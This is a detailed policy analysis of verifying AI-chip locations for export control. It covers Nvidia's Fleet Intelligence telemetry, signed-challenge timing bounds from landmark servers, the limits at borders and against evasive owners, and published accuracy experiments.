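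Nvidia's *Get inventory report* is clearer about what a customer can do with the information. It describes a file that lists serial numbers and locations for the customer's whole fleet, and that Nvidia will sign with its own key on request. A BIS official could check the signature to confirm that the operator had not edited the file after downloading it, but the signature would not show whether the location Nvidia recorded was accurate.

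The report also gives the date each server enrolled and, if someone removed it from the service, the date of removal. A removed server stays in the report, and enrolling it again does not reset the original enrolment date. Suppose that 50 servers enrol in Johor in March and stop reporting in June. An auditor who asks for the year's inventory will see both events, unless the customer has shortened how long the service keeps data, which was 365 days by default in the first version of the user guide. The auditor will not see where the servers went, and they might be in China, broken, or sold to another company nearby.

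### Old chips and new ones

At its general release in May 2026, the service supported three generations of data-centre GPU, which are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Version 1.4 added data-centre models from two older families, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, including the Ampere-based A100, which went on sale in 2020. Monitoring software can therefore cover much of the hardware Nvidia has already sold, without changes to the chips, if the owner installs it.

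Attestation covers fewer chips. Nvidia limited it to Blackwell and Vera Rubin when it introduced the feature in May. The official who spoke to Reuters had said earlier that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere, and that Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. Under that limit, an A100 or an H200 can appear on the dashboard with a serial number and a city, but without cryptographic proof that the GPU with that serial number is in the server. This gap is significant because the H200 is the chip that Washington licenses for sale to China. The gap hardly matters if the operator is honest, because the serial number will be right anyway.

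### What the operator can turn off, and what Nvidia sees

The operator controls nearly everything the agent sends. The configuration page has separate switches for performance metrics, fault events, machine information, health checks, the inventory and attestation. The operator can also reduce the health report from once a minute to once a day. The "unenroll" command deletes the credentials and ends all reporting to Nvidia until the operator enrols the server again.

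No switch on the page is labelled "location". If Nvidia works out the location from the connection itself, an operator could prevent this only by ending the connection. An operator without an outside connection can use an offline mode, which collects readings for a set time and saves them to a file. An air-gapped data centre could give that telemetry to an auditor, but reply times can't be measured from a file, so it can't support the kind of location check the Nvidia official described.

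All these switches are good design for an optional maintenance tool, but they are awkward now that Nvidia requires some customers to run the software. A cloud company could install the agent, turn off attestation, and still technically be using Fleet Intelligence. It is unclear which settings Nvidia will insist on, or how it will deal with a customer whose machines keep dropping offline.

The reports go to Nvidia's servers, where customers log in to view them. Nvidia therefore has each enrolled machine's serial numbers, public address and recorded location, along with details such as its name and its addresses on the operator's private network. Nvidia also wrote in May that it would gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all its customers to build models that predict failures.

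Nvidia has these records, so at least for these GPUs it can no longer say that it has no information, but it is unclear whether it reads them. Its technical pages describe a tool for customers to look at their own fleets, and its announcement of 30 November 2026 also describes customers verifying their products "for BIS audits". Neither shows whether Nvidia's export compliance staff can search the customers' data, or whether they are alerted when a server enrolled in Singapore connects from Shanghai. Such an alert would be trivial to build once the country is in the database. Export law can treat wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge, so Nvidia would be unwise to collect the country data and never look at it.

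Nvidia cannot use the agent to disable anything. When it announced the software in December 2025, it wrote that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", and repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches. Tom's Hardware noted that if Nvidia found through the portal that some of its GPUs had been smuggled into China, it could not switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

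Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check that the program only reads. The code doesn't show what is in the silicon, so they can't use it to check the claim about the chips. Publishing the code also lets an owner write a version of the agent that sends whatever the owner likes.

### What usage data gives away

An operator might reasonably worry more about revealing what its customers are doing than which city its GPUs are in. The configuration page lists everything the agent can monitor, including clocks, power, heat, memory, utilisation, disks and the links between GPUs. The list does not include a model's weights, its training data or the questions its users type. High heat and utilisation could come from training a chatbot or simulating the weather.

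Readings from many GPUs together would be more informative. Companies that train a large model usually keep thousands of GPUs busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Demand for a finished model tends to rise and fall with its users' waking hours. Someone with a reading every minute from a whole cluster could probably tell whether it was training a model or running a finished one, if the operator wasn't trying to disguise the work. Experiments would be needed to show how reliably, and Nvidia's documentation does not report any.

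The data would also show roughly how much computing is being done. If 10,000 GPUs run at 90% utilisation for 30 days, they do about 6.5 million GPU-hours of work. A regulator could infer from this that somebody is running a large project, but could not identify the tenant, because the readings look the same whether the tenant is in Berlin or Beijing.

An operator can turn off the agent's performance metrics and leave its inventory and attestation running. The location check should work just as well, since it doesn't depend on how hard a chip is working. Nvidia's own example of a component to leave out is the most intrusive one, which collects detailed profiling counters. This weakens the objection that location checks expose commercial secrets, at least for software built like this, though an operator that names its servers after its clients would still reveal information about them.

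### Why Google has it easier

Sources told Reuters that Google tracks its in-house AI chips "and others", so it apparently also tracks chips that it bought. The story does not describe how Google does this, although people often cite Google's tracking as proof that locating chips is simple.

The method may rely on records of where each server is installed rather than on signal timing. A company that runs its own building can record each server's rack and network socket, which locates every chip to within a metre or two. Google also controls what software its servers run at startup and can collect telemetry from them without anyone's permission. When a server stops reporting, a technician can go and inspect it.

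Nvidia has no automatic right to this information from a customer's data centre in Kuala Lumpur. It has to persuade the operator to install the agent, or require it by contract, and then rely on the operator to keep the agent running.

Nvidia is in much the same position as Google for one part of its business, its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. Nvidia wrote in May that Fleet Intelligence draws on its experience running "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" there. An Nvidia page from the early-access period, when the company appears to have called Fleet Intelligence "GPU Health", put the number only in the thousands. Either the fleet grew very fast or Nvidia's marketing was careless with the figures. If the larger number is right, Nvidia was already monitoring more GPUs for itself than Fleet Intelligence covers for customers.

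### From an optional extra to a condition of supply

After the private demonstrations and the announcement of December 2025, Nvidia developed the software with early users such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, and made it generally available in May 2026. In both the December announcement and the May introduction, Nvidia presented the software as a way to keep GPUs running and save power, and did not mention smuggling. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised it for catching failures early. Operators had a reason to install it unrelated to export control, which probably helped it spread.

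By early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to the report on which Tom's Hardware based *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement covering all neoclouds outside the United States.

The 100,000 or more GPUs that the tool covered by then are a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia does not publish a count of its GPUs in use, but its sales allow a rough estimate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's valuation of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 works out at about $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, the $265 billion of data-centre computing products that Nvidia sold in the two years to January 2026 would amount to 5.3 to 7.4 million GPUs, of which Fleet Intelligence would cover 1% to 2%.

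The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some of the revenue came from products other than GPUs, and Blackwell chips cost more than the chips smuggled in 2024, so the true number sold in those two years may be lower and the share higher. But the calculation also leaves out everything Nvidia sold before and since, which would lower the share. Even if the share were double the estimate, more than 95% of the chips would be outside the system. The tool also covers fewer GPUs than CNAS thinks smugglers moved in a single year, unless the actual number covered is much larger than Nvidia's "over 100,000".

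The coverage is still large enough to answer the trade associations' doubts about feasibility. Nvidia has built a version that runs on several generations of chip, uses very little of a server's capacity, is free to the customer and can add a machine to the dashboard within minutes. Writing the software for a willing operator is therefore not an obstacle. The number of GPUs enrolled does not measure how often the software gets the country right, because it would be the same whether 100,000 entries were correct or 90,000.

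The new requirement should widen coverage, because Nvidia has something the operators want. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a report for the trade publication CRN, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia. Under rules BIS issued in November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Rudometkin complained about the extra compliance work for honest customers, but said that if using Fleet Intelligence would help get them approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

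This leverage depends on a company hoping to buy more chips from Nvidia or its partners, so it doesn't work on someone who buys used servers through a reseller, ships them to Shenzhen, and will never log in to Nvidia's portal or install the agent. The requirement also names only neoclouds outside the United States, so it would seem to exclude American neoclouds and any shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use.

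Nvidia could still learn something from a GPU that has not enrolled if it knew which GPUs to expect. It has the serial numbers of the chips it sold, and the server makers can record which chips went to which neocloud. Someone could compare those records with the list of enrolled GPUs and ask each operator about the missing ones. This would require cooperation from the server makers and a lot of tedious matching, but no new technology. It is not clear whether Nvidia plans to do it.

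## How reply times and built-in keys can bound a chip's location

The timing method that Nvidia's official described to Reuters comes from research on how to catch cloud companies moving their customers' data abroad to save money. Using it on a GPU requires a network connection, trusted servers at known locations, and a secret key inside the chip that the chip's owner cannot read. Recent data-centre GPUs already contain such a key and are normally installed in servers with a network connection. The argument that location verification needs no new hardware is based on those two facts.

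### A random number, a signature and a stopwatch

The check begins at a landmark server, a trusted machine whose position the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a long random number never used before, and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and the timer shows how long the answer took. O'Gara and colleagues describe this exchange inside an encrypted connection.

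The number must be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise, a chip in Shanghai could sign it in advance, and the owner could send the signed reply from a rented server near the landmark.

The chip makes the signature with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In an implementation outline with no named author that builds on IAPS's published research, the manufacturer also gives each chip a signed certificate, so the landmark can confirm that a public key belongs to a real chip and look up which one. Full attestation also covers the firmware, as in Fleet Intelligence's daily check, because an owner might otherwise load altered firmware that copies the private key to another machine.

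A smuggler could also forward the challenge to a lawful GPU near the landmark and send back that GPU's prompt reply. The signature would expose this, because the lawful GPU signs with a different key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, address the same trick on rented GPUs that give the renter no usable key. They identify the chip by tiny, stable differences in how long its parts take to reach memory. A smuggler with a stolen key could still fake the chip's location, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract one.

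Most GPUs cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor, which the owner controls, handles the network and passes messages to and from the GPU. The owner's control does no harm if the GPU has to sign every timed challenge, because a processor far from its GPU would have to wait for the signature to arrive. It would be a serious flaw if the GPU signed only once, at login, and the landmark then timed ordinary messages, because the processor could be in Singapore and the GPU in Shanghai, and the landmark would measure the distance to the processor. The implementation outline says that the processor should only relay messages the GPU has signed, and a verifier would need to apply that rule to the timed messages too.

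The owner's clock does not matter, because the landmark can do all the timing with its own.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Call this speed *v*. Suppose the landmark measures a round-trip time *T*, and the chip needs at least a time *p* to produce its signature. The signal then had at most *T* − *p* for the journey out and back. In that time it covered at most *v* × (*T* − *p*), and the chip can be no further away than half of that:

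*distance* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

With *v* at 200 km per millisecond, each millisecond of round-trip travel time allows 100 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km, even if signing took no time. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 ms to reply, even over a perfectly straight cable.

Beijing is an easy case, but a verifier who wants to rule out China has to rule out the nearest part of it. That is the island of Hainan, leaving aside disputed islets in the South China Sea.

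| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Fastest reply at fibre speed | Fastest reply at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

Any reply within about 19 ms therefore shows that the chip is outside China. The 4 ms reply is well under that limit, but it does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because much of peninsular Malaysia and a good deal of Sumatra are also within 400 km.

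The formula is safe only if *p* is the chip's shortest possible processing time. Suppose the landmark measures a reply time of 14 ms, and signing takes between 8 and 10 ms. Subtracting 8 leaves 6 ms of travel and a bound of 600 km. Subtracting 10 would give a bound of 400 km, but a chip that signed in 8 ms could be 600 km away. Each millisecond of uncertainty about processing time adds 100 km to the bound.

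IAPS leaves processing time out of its formula, which is the same as setting *p* to zero. This is the most cautious choice, but it can make a chip that takes 10 ms to sign seem up to 1,000 km further away than it is. An engineer could reduce this error by making the timed step very quick. The GPU could first return a short code computed from the challenge and a secret it already shares with the landmark, then produce the slower signature.

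Congestion and detours can also add to the reply time but never reduce it, so the landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the lowest result. The implementation outline suggests about 20 measurements in a row. It also suggests flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

### Why a slow reply proves very little

A fast reply can prove that a chip is near a landmark, because no signal travels faster than light, but a slow reply can never prove that the chip is far away. Its owner can always delay a reply by holding the message for a few milliseconds or sending it through another continent. Alpay and Alpay therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence". For example, a 4 ms reply to Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a 45 ms reply does not show that it is in Beijing, because a badly connected server in Johor might take that long too.

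A long delay over the ordinary internet does not necessarily mean a long distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. The formula converts 356 ms into a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so the measurement does not rule out any location.

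This limitation is less serious than it might seem, because an honest owner wants to prove that the chip is nearby. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst when a reply is slow, and IAPS proposes a hard time limit, after which the verifier treats a restricted location as possible. Under such a rule, a VPN doesn't help a smuggler, because routing a chip's traffic from Shanghai through a server in Singapore slows the reply and the chip still fails the check. Some honest operators with poor connections will also fail, so a failed check should lead to questions rather than accusations.

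A successful check also bounds the chip's location only at the moment of the reply. The owner could unplug the server afterward and ship it elsewhere, so a verifier has to repeat the check and notice when the replies stop.

The speed of light in fibre is a practical limit only for cables. Radio signals, and lasers in space, travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a private radio or laser link could in principle reply faster than any cable allows. IAPS doubts that this would be easy, partly because converting the signal between fibre and radio at each end takes time. A verifier worried about such links can use 300 instead of 200 in the formula, which gives a bound that no technology can beat. But the test would then be harder for honest owners to pass. Based on some experiments with real reply times, IAPS thinks that perhaps more than half of nearby chips would fail to prove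 that they are nearby.

A worked example from IAPS shows why. A company runs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way travel time is 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is not in China. This is correct by only about 27 km, since the closest point of China, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka. Part of North Korea is inside the circle, but IAPS rules it out because the country's connections are too poor to produce such a quick reply. At 300 km per millisecond, the circle grows to 1,400 km and reaches Shanghai, so the same travel time no longer proves that the chip is outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this.

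If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 ms and the bound to 4,848 km, although the real distance is under 1,400 km. The circle includes both Shanghai and all of Japan. The verifier can say only that the chip might be in China, and that a chip in Tokyo would normally have replied faster.

### The trouble with borders

The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart. Light in fibre makes the round trip in 0.3 ms, so an uncertainty of 1 ms in processing time makes a chip's distance uncertain by more than three times the gap between the cities. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so BIS does not need to tell these two apart. But the same problem arises wherever a data centre is close to a border where export rules change.

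Moving the landmark does not avoid this problem. Suppose a data centre is *c* kilometres from the border and *x* kilometres from the landmark, and the reply arrives *e* milliseconds later than it would with a straight cable and a perfectly known signing time. The bound is then *x* + 100*e* kilometres. To rule out the nearest point across the border, the bound must be less than the distance from the landmark to that point, which is at most *x* + *c*. So 100*e* must be less than *c*, wherever the landmark is.

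For a data centre 20 km from the border, routers, bends in the cable and uncertainty about signing time can therefore add no more than 0.2 ms in total. Extra landmarks improve the odds that one will have a path with little enough added delay, but they do not raise the limit, because at least one landmark must still rule out the nearest point across the border by itself.

Other places have more room for delay in the reply time. By IAPS's figures, Gdansk in Poland has roughly 1 ms because it is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and Hanoi, less than 200 km from China, has under 2 ms. The implementation outline says the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas need especially dense landmarks. Even those may not be enough for a few sites, where an inspector with a list of serial numbers would be a better use of money.

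### How several landmarks narrow the region

The reply time to each landmark puts the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with two landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose the GPU that answered Singapore in 4 ms also answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 2 ms. It must then be within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Singapore, about 300 km away. It could still be in a strip of Sumatra, which a third landmark might rule out.

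As long as each circle's radius is a true upper bound on the chip's distance from the center, the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. An owner who adds delay makes the circles and their overlap larger, but the overlap still contains the chip.

But real cables rarely run straight, so the circles are often much too big. IAPS traced traffic from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, along a route of 11,050 km. Many schemes therefore replace the physical limit with a calibrated one. Landmarks time each other's replies, and the system uses those measurements to estimate how far away a machine with a given delay is. The outline proposes a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall under. O'Gara and colleagues describe other approaches, including probability maps built from past data and a method that still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks.

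Calibration makes the estimate more precise but gives up the physical guarantee. Suppose the calibration curve puts a chip that replies in 10 ms within 600 km, because that is true of nearly all ordinary traffic. Someone who leases a private, direct cable, known as dark fibre, could get the same 10 ms from almost 1,000 km away, and the chip would appear much closer than it was. IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues both worry about dark fibre for this reason. The plain fibre bound would still hold, because dark fibre only removes the delay that congestion and detours would have added.

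The number of landmarks needed depends on what they have to show. IAPS thought in 2024 that several dozen worldwide would probably be enough to show that chips are *not* in a restricted country. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe would need only several each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, each landmark might cover only one large city or region.

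Working out where a chip is takes far more servers. The outline cites research that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The estimate of how many servers are needed has risen as the goal has become more ambitious, and Transformer reports a later IAPS figure of 100 to 500 near the world's main data centres. Existing servers can be used, as in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that ran on servers rented from Google.

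The bound is valid only if the landmark reports the reply time accurately. A landmark that measured 40 ms and reported 4 ms would make a chip appear 3,600 km closer. Landmarks inside China would give better readings there, but the Chinese authorities could tamper with them. Proving that a chip is in Malaysia is simpler and avoids this problem, because it takes landmarks in or near Malaysia and none in China.

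### What would have to change in the chips

The 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne is the usual starting point for the claim that software is enough. They distinguish finding a chip anywhere in the world, which they consider unsolved against a capable opponent, from showing that a chip is outside restricted countries, which they think chip makers should probably support as soon as possible. On the chip's side, they say the second task needs a unique secret key in protected storage, a narrow interface through which the chip can answer challenges, and a program to talk to the landmarks.

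Brass and Aarne think a firmware update could probably supply the missing parts on existing chips from Nvidia and AMD. Their evidence is better for Nvidia, whose GPUs contain a small security processor that can do cryptography. The H100 also has a protected mode, built for confidential computing, that could support location checks. For AMD, they say only that its GPUs "likely" include something comparable.

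Avellar and Grunewald turned the idea into a plan in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026), and they think it could be working in about a year. Chip makers would issue the firmware and software and set up landmarks near the main data-centre hubs. BIS would periodically ask exporters or operators to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. The changes to the chip are almost the same as in 2024, but by September 2026 someone had built a rudimentary version on the H100, and Nvidia had confirmed that it was developing its own, which was to appear first on Blackwell.

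The prototype is good evidence that an H100 already has the parts for a basic check, which may not need new firmware. Attestation schemes normally sign a number chosen by the questioner so that nobody can replay old answers. A program on the server could therefore pass the landmark's challenge to the existing attestation function and return the signed result. New firmware would be more useful for making the signing time short and predictable, which tightens the bound, and for making the program harder to bypass.

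Older chips are harder to locate this way. An update can add a program to a GPU that has already been sold, but it cannot safely add a secret key, because the owner might read the key during the update. So the chip needs to have left the factory with a protected key. The H100 and later Nvidia data-centre GPUs did. It is less clear which earlier chips did, and the papers give little detail on other companies' chips.

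A chip may also have a key that its owner can misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and says new chips could be needed. An owner who reinstalls an older version also brings back its bugs, one of which might expose the key. The same paper rates timing checks as highly feasible but expects them to take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald expect one. The estimates may differ partly because a treaty check has to hold up against governments, while an export check is useful if it catches resellers.

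Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as "not invasive" and its effectiveness as high, level with on-site inspections. The effectiveness rating seems generous because, as they acknowledge, the method cannot locate a chip until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. A GPU diverted from a warehouse would never have answered a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald want to use timing alongside inspections, and the two complement each other well because dummy hardware with copied serial-number labels might fool an inspector but could not sign a challenge.

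One proposal would have chip makers run the landmarks, the servers that time chips' replies. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's option is stronger because a chip maker would be timing its own customers' chips, and whoever records the reply times controls how far away the chips appear to be.

### Satellites, internet addresses and special hardware

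A satellite receiver is an alternative that is far more precise, to between 3 and 100 metres in most conditions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists GPS built into the chip among the main options and describes the methods as relatively mature. They are mature in phones, but in a data centre metal racks and thick walls block the signal, so the owner would have to run a cable to an antenna outside.

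The bigger weakness is that GPS signals can be faked. A receiver works out its position from the signals that reach it, and civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Galileo, the European system, now offers signals with a cryptographic signature, but a chip's owner could record genuine signals in one place and play them back in another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a secure clock near the chip to detect the delay. With an antenna and a clock, satellite positioning could be a good supplement for the few data centres too close to a border for timing to work, but requiring it everywhere would mean new equipment at every site.

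Looking up the location of an internet address is the quickest method to deploy and the easiest to fool. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a lapsed proposal to the internet's main standards body, the IETF, calls this kind of location check "easily spoofed" with a VPN or proxy. The lookup is still useful as a cross-check. If the address points to Penang and the reply time is consistent with Penang, an owner lying about the location would have had to make both match. A record of the route the messages took can add a third check.

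A dedicated security module could eventually do better than any of these. The usual proposal is FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor packaged with the AI chip that could check its location and enforce other rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks would take less than a year once such a module existed. It also notes that a strong version would make location less important, because a regulator could control what a chip did wherever it was. But the module would first have to be designed, tested and manufactured, and it would not help locate the millions of GPUs that Nvidia has already sold.

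## How well location checks work in tests and against a resisting owner

The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Delays in real cables and routers determine how close that limit is to the chip's actual distance. Researchers measured this gap on ordinary computers for years before anyone proposed location checks for AI chips, and supporters of the checks still rely mainly on those older experiments.

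### Experiments on ordinary computers

Some early work dealt with website visitors who lie about where they are. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes a test on 80 North American computers in PlanetLab, a shared research network. Three computers acted as landmarks at the corners of a triangle, and the test checked whether each of the other 77 was inside it. Over 34 triangles, the method had a false-acceptance rate of 1.0% and a false-rejection rate of 2.0%. The researchers took 600 measurements per computer, but 100 worked almost as well. With only ten, the rates rose to 2.1% and 4.1%.

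These rates leave out computers that were inside the triangle but close to its edge. The cut-off was a distance from the nearest side of a tenth of that side's length. In an equilateral triangle, the excluded strip makes up 57% of the area. It would be about 27 km wide in the smallest triangles and over 100 km wide in the largest. The published rates don't cover sites like a data centre near a border.

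False rejections would also be distributed differently for GPUs. Those in the same data centre share an internet connection, so they would tend to pass or fail together. A 2% rate across 500 data centres would mean about ten sites where every chip failed. If the cause were an indirect cable route, the same ten sites would fail each time. The implementation outline that builds on IAPS's research suggests repeating the measurements over hours or days. This helps with congestion but not with a permanent detour, though ten sites are few enough for someone to visit.

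The claim that timing can place a chip to within about 100 km comes largely from *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021). They built the system for Nym, a privacy network whose servers belong to many different people. They could not assume any landmark was honest, so they had the servers time one another. In a simulation of 1,000 servers in 15 European countries, the median error was 103 km and the system chose the right country 92% of the time. In a live test on 943 European servers, the median error was 60 km.

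The average error in the live test was 178 km, three times the median, so a minority of the estimates must have been very bad. Some of the error may come from the "true" locations, which the servers' operators had entered themselves, usually as the name of a town. Kohls and Diaz found that using 40 other servers as landmarks instead of 80 changed the median error by less than half a kilometre. The direction of the landmarks mattered more. Spain is at the corner of Europe, and 95% of the failed checks on Spanish servers involved landmarks that were mostly on one side. A network for checking chips in Malaysia would therefore benefit from landmarks in Indonesia as well as Thailand.

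Getting the country wrong 8% of the time is less serious for export control than it sounds, because mistakes were most likely between small neighbours. BIS would not care if a check confused Belgium with the Netherlands, but it would care a great deal if one confused Vietnam with China. None of these experiments took place in South-East Asia, where much of the suspected diversion happens.

Kohls and Diaz also simulated servers that gave false locations. When up to 50 of the 1,000 servers claimed to be in the wrong country, between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded. The researchers then added a score for how well each server's timings fitted together, and no false claim succeeded until dishonest servers made up about 30% of the network, when three did. By that point the system was also rejecting 105 honest servers. A chip check should be easier to defend, because the owner controls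 only one end of the measurement. Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) for cases where some landmarks are dishonest too, and built it into a working system.

Some older timing methods were much easier to fool. According to Abdou and van Oorschot, an attacker could make a machine appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of a place they chose, partly because ordinary pings don't protect the timing. The signed replies in the chip proposals close that gap. How easily Nvidia's software can be fooled therefore depends heavily on whether it times signed replies or ordinary network messages, and Nvidia has not published which it uses.

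### Tests on machines with GPUs

As of early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor anyone else appears to have published a trial of the method that the chip proposals describe. Such a trial would have GPUs at known addresses sign timed challenges, then compare the results with the addresses. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to beat such a check either.

The closest thing is the June 2026 experiment by Alpay and Alpay on rented GPUs. Their first run used 30 landmarks and a server that was supposed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It ruled out nine wrong locations, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik. (The paper counts 11 decoys, though its table lists only ten.)

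They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, and did much better. With 168 devices, they placed a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device alone put the chip within 79 km of that device. For an older V100 they used 167 devices, but the result was accurate only to 270 km, because the tightest limit from any single device was a radius of 298 km. Since the two tests used almost the same number of devices, having one close by seems to matter far more than having many.

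One more device replied in the B200 run. It reported a time of under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible, so the location was presumably wrong. Alpay and Alpay could spot the error easily because they had 168 other readings. In a network with three or four landmarks per country, a mistake like that could place a chip in the wrong country.

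The experiment is seriously limited as a test of chip location because the landmarks timed a reply from the server's network port, and the GPU took no part in it. Alpay and Alpay recorded a hardware fingerprint of the GPU in the same certificate, but the fingerprint doesn't show that the GPU was where the reply came from. The three servers they located were also rented from owners who were not trying to hide anything.

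The demonstration on Nvidia's H100 was closer to the real proposal because it used the chip's ability to prove its identity. But neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give figures for the demonstration's accuracy.

Nvidia must have far more data than anyone else, but has published no error rate. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* repeats the company's comparison with looking up an internet address, but gives no error rate either. Kohls and Diaz cite a finding that gives a rough estimate for such lookups. Of 6,042 servers in Tor, an anonymity network, 194 (about 3%) were in a different country from the one listed in the address database. Tor's servers may be unusual, so the rate for data centres could well be lower. Nvidia could measure its own error rate with little effort, because it knows the delivery addresses of much of its hardware and could compare them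 with the locations its software reports for the 100,000 or more GPUs it covers.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the start-up Lucid Computing, announces an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute will run the attacks and set the test plan without showing it to Lucid first, and the results will be published even if they are unfavourable. One goal is to detect when the GPUs are moved without authorisation. The project sets a maximum error for estimates of computing work, but none in kilometres for location. It also adds new hardware to the servers, so a success would not show that software alone is enough.

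The trade associations' complaint that the technology is "untested" is therefore fair if it means that nobody has published how often a check on real AI chips identifies the correct country. Even the implementation outline, which argues for the system, says its accuracy in permitted countries still needs "empirical validation". The complaint is much weaker if it means that nobody knows how to build such a system. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that Nvidia had acknowledged by 19 May 2025 that it could feasibly develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including location. That was within two weeks of the Reuters story that paraphrased the company as saying it could not track its chips.

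Advocates overstate the evidence too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says timing can determine a chip's location within about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 result and the median from the Nym test support this as a typical error where landmarks are close, but not as a maximum, and the V100 result was more than three times worse.

### When a chip stops answering

All these experiments involved machines that replied. If a chip doesn't reply, there is no reply time to use to draw a circle around its possible locations. The last successful check shows where the chip was then, but a cargo plane can get from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen in about four hours. After one missed daily check, the chip could be almost anywhere in the world, or it could still be in the same rack, disconnected by a loose cable.

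A missed check-in can still be informative, depending on how often chips miss them for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 5,000 GPUs would lose 22 or 23 a year. If 500 disappeared in a week and never came back, hardware faults would be an unlikely explanation. Short gaps in check-ins are much harder to interpret, because maintenance, power cuts and new firewall rules all cause them, and nobody seems to have published how often.

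The implementation outline would require operators to report when a chip goes offline for resale or retirement. Honest sellers would then leave a record, so a chip that stopped responding without one would stand out more.

If a chip misses a check-in, the vendor can act only against the company that was supposed to have it. The vendor can ask for an explanation, refuse to sell the company more chips or, in South-East Asia, threaten a cloud provider's status as an official partner. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. None of these measures disables the chip, which will keep working offline.

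Avellar and Grunewald propose another response that doesn't need a network connection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They rate this as highly effective, while CSET considers timing checks more robust than mail-in inspections. Timing checks don't work at all if the owner keeps the chip offline, so a mail-in request seems a sensible follow-up in that case.

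These measures all work only if there is still a company to contact. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often re-export chips through a shell company that then disappears. In that case, the vendor would learn that some chips were missing but would be unable to reach the company.

### Chips that never check in

A chip that never receives the software never reports its location. Nearly every AI chip in use is in this position, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. It would be stronger evidence if more lawful owners enrolled.

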